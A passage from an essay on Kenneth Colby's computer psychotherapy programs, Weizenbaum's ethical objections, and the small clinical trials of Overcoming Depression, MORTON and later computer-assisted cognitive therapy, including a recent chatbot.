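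Colby's fullest answer to a charge of illusion again concerns PARRY. As he described the criticism, people see the model answer a few questions well, assume there is much more behind the answers, and so fall for "a conjurer's trick". He replied that PARRY does reasonably well at being paranoid and at being a patient but fails at being a person, because it has too little knowledge. He added that giving it more facts without improving the program could make it worse, and that PARRY was in any case "not the real thing". He also said that people judging a conversation by teletype will accept almost anything as human.

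That is a good defense of a scientific model, whose audience can read how it works, but a much weaker defense of a program for patients. A psychiatrist who mistakes PARRY for a real patient loses nothing, but a depressed person who mistakes a program for someone who cares may confide in it, follow its advice and put off looking for other help. If people accept almost anything as human, a therapy program has to do more to correct them.

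Colby seems to have expected patients to know they were using a program, since his remark that they could laugh at its mistakes makes little sense otherwise. A clear label would prevent the plainest form of deception, which is letting patients believe that a person is typing. They might still feel that the program cares, as the secretary's case suggests. Researchers could ask users what they believe after reading the label and test whether the treatment still works for them. If it helped only those who thought the program cared about them, Colby would have had to choose between being honest with patients and helping them.

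In *My first published criticism of the computer industry*, an account of a 1978 news item, the programmer Greg Bryant recalls taking deception to be the book's primary point. But in his answer to McCarthy, Weizenbaum said that his objection was "basically" about the patient's self-image. He would still have opposed a program that avoided deception by announcing on every screen that it was a machine.

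Colby returned to these questions in "Computer psychotherapists" (1980) and "Ethics of computer-assisted psychotherapy" (1986). Ranisch and Meier omit both papers from their account of the dispute. Ford cites both in a 1993 review, *Ethical and professional issues in computer-assisted therapy*, as retorts to Weizenbaum's "oft-quoted objections". Ford discusses the exchange under clinicians' resistance and treats validation and the independent use of self-help software as separate issues.

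### What trial results could settle

Ranisch and Meier see two lasting positions in the dispute. They call Weizenbaum's "human exceptionalism" because it stresses what machines lack and the human relationship that care requires, and Colby's "computational pragmatism" because it judges a program by its effects. They contrast Weizenbaum with Tekin and Delehanty, who worry that chatbots cannot reflect on themselves and may therefore perform worse. Ranisch and Meier think Tekin and Delehanty would probably accept a chatbot that formed a good therapeutic alliance, the bond between therapist and patient that helps treatment, whereas Weizenbaum would not.

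This reading is right about Weizenbaum's rule about respect and love, but it understates his concern with effects. When he explained his objection to McCarthy, he predicted harm to patients and to culture. A large trial might find that people who used a program recovered as often as those who saw a therapist, knew throughout that it was a machine, and thought no less of themselves afterwards. Weizenbaum would then have been wrong about the effects on patients and about a therapist needing empathy to help them. He could still say that such programs harmed the wider culture in ways the trial did not measure, and that some work belongs to human beings however well a machine does it.

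His concern about responsibility would also remain after the trial. In 1972 he wrote that "no human is any longer responsible" for what a machine says, which leaves nobody to argue with. A clinic could largely address this by making a named therapist answerable for the program's replies, but someone who buys the program to use at home has no such therapist.

No result could establish Colby's premise that results should decide the matter, either. That premise needs an argument, as does the claim that therapy belongs to human beings. Weizenbaum told McCarthy that people do not need expert guidance on moral questions. If so, it is hard to see why a patient who knows exactly what the program is, and prefers it, should need Weizenbaum's permission to use it, unless that choice harms other people. He would presumably answer that it harms the culture, which is the prediction a clinical trial is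 least able to test.

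## Colby's later software and the evidence on whether it helps

The software Colby defended changed substantially after Weizenbaum attacked it. In 1966 he had planned a program that would hold open-ended conversations with patients in understaffed hospitals. By 1990 he was selling a personal computer program that taught one kind of therapy for one illness, often to people who used it alone. He always believed that patients should be able to type whatever they liked, but the trials offer less support for this than for any other part of his approach.

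### From the hospital to the home

Cognitive therapy suits a computer better than the interpretive conversation Colby had first tried to automate, because a programmer can turn its principles into lessons and exercises. Selmi and colleagues list three: thoughts create moods, the thoughts of depressed people are negative, and those thoughts are almost always distorted. They doubted that computers would ever deliver ordinary psychotherapy, but expected them to be able to deliver packaged treatments for specific problems. Colby had come to cognitive therapy through his work on paranoia. In 1979 he used his computer simulation of paranoia to suggest ways of treating paranoid conditions with cognitive therapy.

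Colby also came to picture patients using the computer at home. In *Reloading a Human Memory*, a short 1985 article in *AI Magazine*, he described a man who had lost much of his memory of his past after a stroke. Colby planned to collect stories about the man's life from documents, his wife and his friends, and put them on diskettes. The man could call up each story by keyword on his own computer and read it aloud, practicing at his own pace "with no one looking over his shoulder". Working unobserved was also much of the appeal of Colby's later therapy program. The article was about ethics, so it reported no results.

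To show the danger, Colby added a fictional ending. In it, the professor murders a rival, plants the details of the crime among the man's memories, and lets him go to prison for it. Colby asked who could be trusted not to instill false memories and predicted that people would ask of AI research in general "whether it should be done". Weizenbaum had asked almost the same question in 1976, and Colby had dismissed it.

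Colby changed his mind less than it appears. He thought AI researchers should be ready to debate such questions, but he didn't concede that the critics might be right. He wanted colleagues to do the ethical monitoring and hoped to avoid "federal watchdog agencies". He cited the alarm over recombinant DNA as a warning, because he thought the predictions of disaster had come from ignorance. He also thought the people involved in each case bore the final responsibility, and that no committee could take it from them. His own fable fits badly with this position, because its villain is an expert whom the patient trusts, and the patient can't remember his past well enough to check what the expert tells him.

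In 1989 Colby and his son Peter founded Malibu Artificial Intelligence Works to develop and market Overcoming Depression. The US Navy and the Department of Veterans Affairs, both respectable customers, used the program, but the fact that they bought it is not evidence that patients got better.

### How Overcoming Depression worked

The program had two parts, according to *Computer-Assisted Cognitive Therapy for Depression*. One presented written information about depression, and the other simulated a dialogue between a therapist and a patient. The dialogue came out of decades of work. Colby's 1999 chapter cites a 1967 paper on understanding typed language in a restricted context and a 1977 paper on combining pattern matching with parsing, the analysis of a sentence's grammar. Restricting the subject to depression helps because the program has fewer kinds of sentence to handle.

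According to the company's description, quoted in a MetaFilter forum discussion titled *Overcome Depression* (2002), the developers worked from 70,000 words in which 35 depressed women described their lives. The program's replies took three grammatical forms (questions, requests and assertions) and covered five kinds of content (beliefs, causes, feelings, desires and actions). If each form can be combined with each kind of content, there are fifteen types of reply, such as a question about the cause of a feeling or an assertion about a belief.

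In the company's sample dialogue, the user has been "down in the dumps" for six months and hates going to work. Much of the dialogue could have come from ELIZA, such as when the program asks what in particular depresses the user, and then what in particular is wrong with the job. But at the end, when the user types about feeling helpless to change anything, the program replies that some of the helplessness comes from a "misconception" that nothing the user does alone can help. ELIZA's DOCTOR script would have turned the remark into another question. Identifying a mistaken belief and attributing the mood to it is a standard technique in cognitive therapy.

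An earlier reply in the same sample, which the company chose for its advertising, is worse. The user mentions being unable to get out of bed, and the program replies that this must be hard "when you have nothing to look forward to". The user hadn't said that, and it is the kind of thought a cognitive therapist wants a patient to question.

In its reply to Spillius about his wife's affection, the program seems to have missed the negative and reversed his meaning. This was not one of the "grammatical glitches" the company warned of, which a charitable user could forgive, and the larger vocabulary Colby wanted would not obviously have fixed it.

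The company called Overcoming Depression the "world's first self-educative computer program" for depression, although Selmi and colleagues had already written a program that taught patients about their illness, without the free dialogue. The company answered the complaint that a program cannot communicate nonverbally by pointing out that a therapist's tone can sound negative and a therapist's face can show boredom or anger. This repeated Colby's earlier argument about the failings of therapists, though the company conceded on its page that a face can also show interest and acceptance.

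The page relied on praise from reviewers as evidence, most of it from the early 1990s. A writer for *Self* magazine said she kept printouts of her sessions in a locked file. By 2002, a year after Colby's death, the company was selling the program, which still ran on MS-DOS, for $39.95. Most people in the forum made fun of the program. One member thought it might help people too distrustful to confide in anyone, until they felt able to talk to another person. This use is plausible, but much more modest than treating depression.

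### The trial with hospital patients

In 1993 Bowers and colleagues published a small randomized trial with depressed patients in a psychiatric hospital. *Computer-Assisted Cognitive Therapy for Depression* reports that a small controlled study of inpatients used Colby's software and that it did not improve their outcomes. In *A systematic review and economic evaluation of computerised cognitive behaviour therapy*, Kaltenthaler, Shackley and colleagues (2002) report that the Bowers trial had 22 patients and compared the computer with a therapist and with the hospital's usual treatment. Patients with the therapist improved more than those with the computer on both measures of depression, a questionnaire that patients fill in (p < 0.049) and an interviewer's rating (p < 0.005). The computer group did no better than the patients who had the usual treatment.

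If the three groups were equal, each had about seven patients, and a trial that small can easily miss a real benefit. Even if the program improved patients' scores by a full standard deviation, a large effect for any treatment of depression, a comparison of two groups of seven would reach statistical significance only about 40 percent of the time. So the trial doesn't prove that the program was useless. Despite its size, though, it did detect an advantage for the therapist, which counts against any claim that the program and the therapist were interchangeable.

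Three patients also dropped out after being assigned to the computer, which is a lot for a trial of this size. Kaltenthaler and colleagues gave the study two points out of five for quality. The low score is partly due to the scale, which gives two points for blinding, and patients will almost always know whether their therapist is a computer. None of the randomized trials in the review scored more than three.

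A benefit is also harder to show in hospital patients, because they already receive care and many are more severely ill than people who buy a program to use at home. Colby could reasonably have said that the trial tested his 1990 product on the wrong people, although they were similar to the people he had wanted to treat in 1966.

### A program that asked multiple-choice questions

Selmi and colleagues took a different approach with their program, which introduced itself as MORTON. It could not interpret much free text, so it relied on multiple-choice questions and short case histories. One exercise teaches that the same event can produce different feelings depending on what a person thinks about it. A boss yells at an employee, who thinks "I can't do anything right", and the patient types a number to choose whether the employee will feel anxious, depressed or angry. The program then repeats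 the question, but this time the employee thinks the boss has some nerve. If the patient picks "depressed" again, the program gives the correct answer, "angry", and explains why.

MORTON also gave patients a depression questionnaire at every session and told them how their score had changed since the week before. This partly answers the worry that a program cannot detect when a patient is getting worse. MORTON still imitated a therapist in some ways, using the first person and calling patients by their first names.

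The group published its trial in 1990 as *Computer-administered cognitive-behavioral therapy for depression*. Volunteers with major or minor depression received six sessions with the computer, received cognitive therapy from a human therapist, or stayed on a waiting list. Both treatment groups did better than the waiting list at the end of treatment and two months later, and they did not differ significantly from each other. Kaltenthaler and colleagues report 36 patients, no dropouts and very large effects at follow-up. On the questionnaire patients filled in themselves, the computer group did better than the waiting list by 1.47 standard deviations and the therapist group by 1.20. On the interviewer's scale, the differences were 1.42 for the computer group and 1.47 for the therapist group.

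With about a dozen patients in each group, these results do not rule out a substantial difference between computer and therapist. On the interviewer's scale, a therapist's true advantage could have been as large as 0.8 of a standard deviation. A waiting list is also a weak control. In 1982 Selmi and colleagues had planned to offer the control group up to two hours of supportive treatment on request, which would have made the comparison more demanding.

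Patients who saw the human therapist gave better ratings on several points, including how well the therapist understood them, but the computer's patients improved about as much. Weizenbaum's claim that a helper has to share in the patient's experience rules out this sort of result, although the trial is small.

The program with better results mostly did without ordinary language, which is a problem for Colby because he had spent decades trying to get computers to understand it. The two trials do not show whether the dialogue caused his program's weaker results, because one treated hospital patients and the other treated volunteers, and they used different control groups. Selmi's trial does suggest that a program can help depressed people without free conversation. Testing whether conversation adds anything would require giving two groups of similar patients the same lessons and only one group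 the dialogue.

Multiple-choice questions can be dull or too easy, but the program can't misread the answers. When patients describe their lives in free text, the program can misunderstand each description. Colby may have been right that patients want to express themselves in their own words, but that doesn't mean they benefit from doing so with a program that often mistakes their meaning. The better-tested program, MORTON, fell out of clinical use because nobody updated it, while Colby sold thousands of copies of his.

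### Books, and therapists with less to do

Kaltenthaler and colleagues found no evidence that computerized cognitive behavior therapy, which is closely related to cognitive therapy but also works on habits, does better than a self-help book. They based this on only two trials, neither of which used Colby's program.

In the first, Ghosh and colleagues compared treatment by a psychiatrist, a computer and a book for 84 people with phobias. This appears to be the finished version of the study that Selmi and colleagues mentioned in 1982. All three groups improved equally, but patients rated the psychiatrist as more tolerant and understanding than the computer or the book. This complicates Colby's point that a computer doesn't look down on anyone. Psychiatrists who take part in research may be kinder than most, but patients also may not find a program tolerant even though it can't feel contempt.

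In the second trial, Jones and colleagues tested a touch-screen version of a printed course for anxiety on 170 people. The printed-course group ended up with better depression scores than the computer group (p = 0.02). But only 24 people had the printed course, and they also had three short appointments to check their progress, while the computer users worked unsupervised. The appointments could explain the difference as easily as the format. Two of the computer users felt that the program had "made things worse".

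The favorable results repeatedly involve human contact. Chen (1995), in *Psychiatric patients find electronic help*, reports on a study at Colby's university of another program, the Therapeutic Learning Program. Patients used it along with a brief visit to a therapist. Their depression, anxiety and stress fell significantly over ten weekly sessions, and they were as satisfied as the control group.

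*Computer-Assisted Cognitive Therapy for Depression* describes a stronger test of the same idea, using software with video and exercises. Its 45 outpatients either had nine full sessions with a therapist, had nine mostly half-length sessions plus time on the computer, or stayed on a waiting list. Using the computer cut the therapist's time from 7.5 hours to about 4.2. Compared with the waiting list, the effect was 1.14 standard deviations with the computer and 1.04 without it, and patients who used the computer learned more about cognitive therapy. But the trial excluded anyone with current suicidal thoughts, and all of its patients had a therapist, so it provides little evidence about people who use a program alone.

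Later trials followed the same plan with more patients. In 2017 researchers at two university clinics gave 154 patients either conventional therapy or an online program with about five hours of a therapist's time. The NNDC, a network of American depression centers, reported in *Research group has shown that computer-assisted therapy works for depression* that the program was "noninferior", meaning that its patients did not do worse by more than a margin the researchers had set. Conventional therapy took over eight more hours of the therapist's time. In 2022 *Effect of Computer-Assisted Cognitive Behavior Therapy vs Usual Care on Depression* reported that, in a trial of 175 primary care patients, adding a program to usual care more than doubled the rate of remission.

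The time saved matters for Colby's argument about access, because a therapist with 1,440 hours a year for patients could treat about 110 people at 13 hours each, or 288 at five hours. Wright (2019), in *Psychotherapy by Computer*, puts the typical figure lower, at one to four hours. Wright's group reviewed 40 studies of computer-assisted therapy for depression and found solid evidence that it works when a helping professional gives modest support. Wright is not a neutral judge, since he has spent much of his career developing such programs, but the finding agrees with the individual trials. This evidence supports the arrangement Colby described in 1966, in which a therapist oversees many patients, better than the unsupervised program he later sold.

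### Conversation again

Programs can now hold the kind of conversation that Colby wanted. Depresh Mode (2025), a podcast about depression, reports that a chatbot called Therabot reduced the symptoms of major depression by 51 percent in a clinical trial led by its guest, Nicholas Jacobson. On the questionnaire that Selmi's patients filled in, a drop of that size would take someone from 28, the top of the moderate range, to about 14, the bottom of the mild range. The chatbot may not have caused all of that drop, because depressed people often improve anyway. In one British trial that Kaltenthaler and colleagues describe, patients who had only their family doctor's usual care were doing as well within a year as those who had therapy. The chatbot's effect is the difference between its users' improvement and that of a comparison group.

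Even so, the result makes Colby's faith in conversation look more reasonable than it did in the 1990s. Overcoming Depression may have failed to help its hospital patients partly because it could interpret so little of what they typed, and modern chatbots interpret ordinary sentences far better. But MORTON's patients also improved a great deal, and they only answered questions and did their homework. To find out whether the conversation itself helps, researchers would need to compare Therabot with a program that teaches the same material without conversation.
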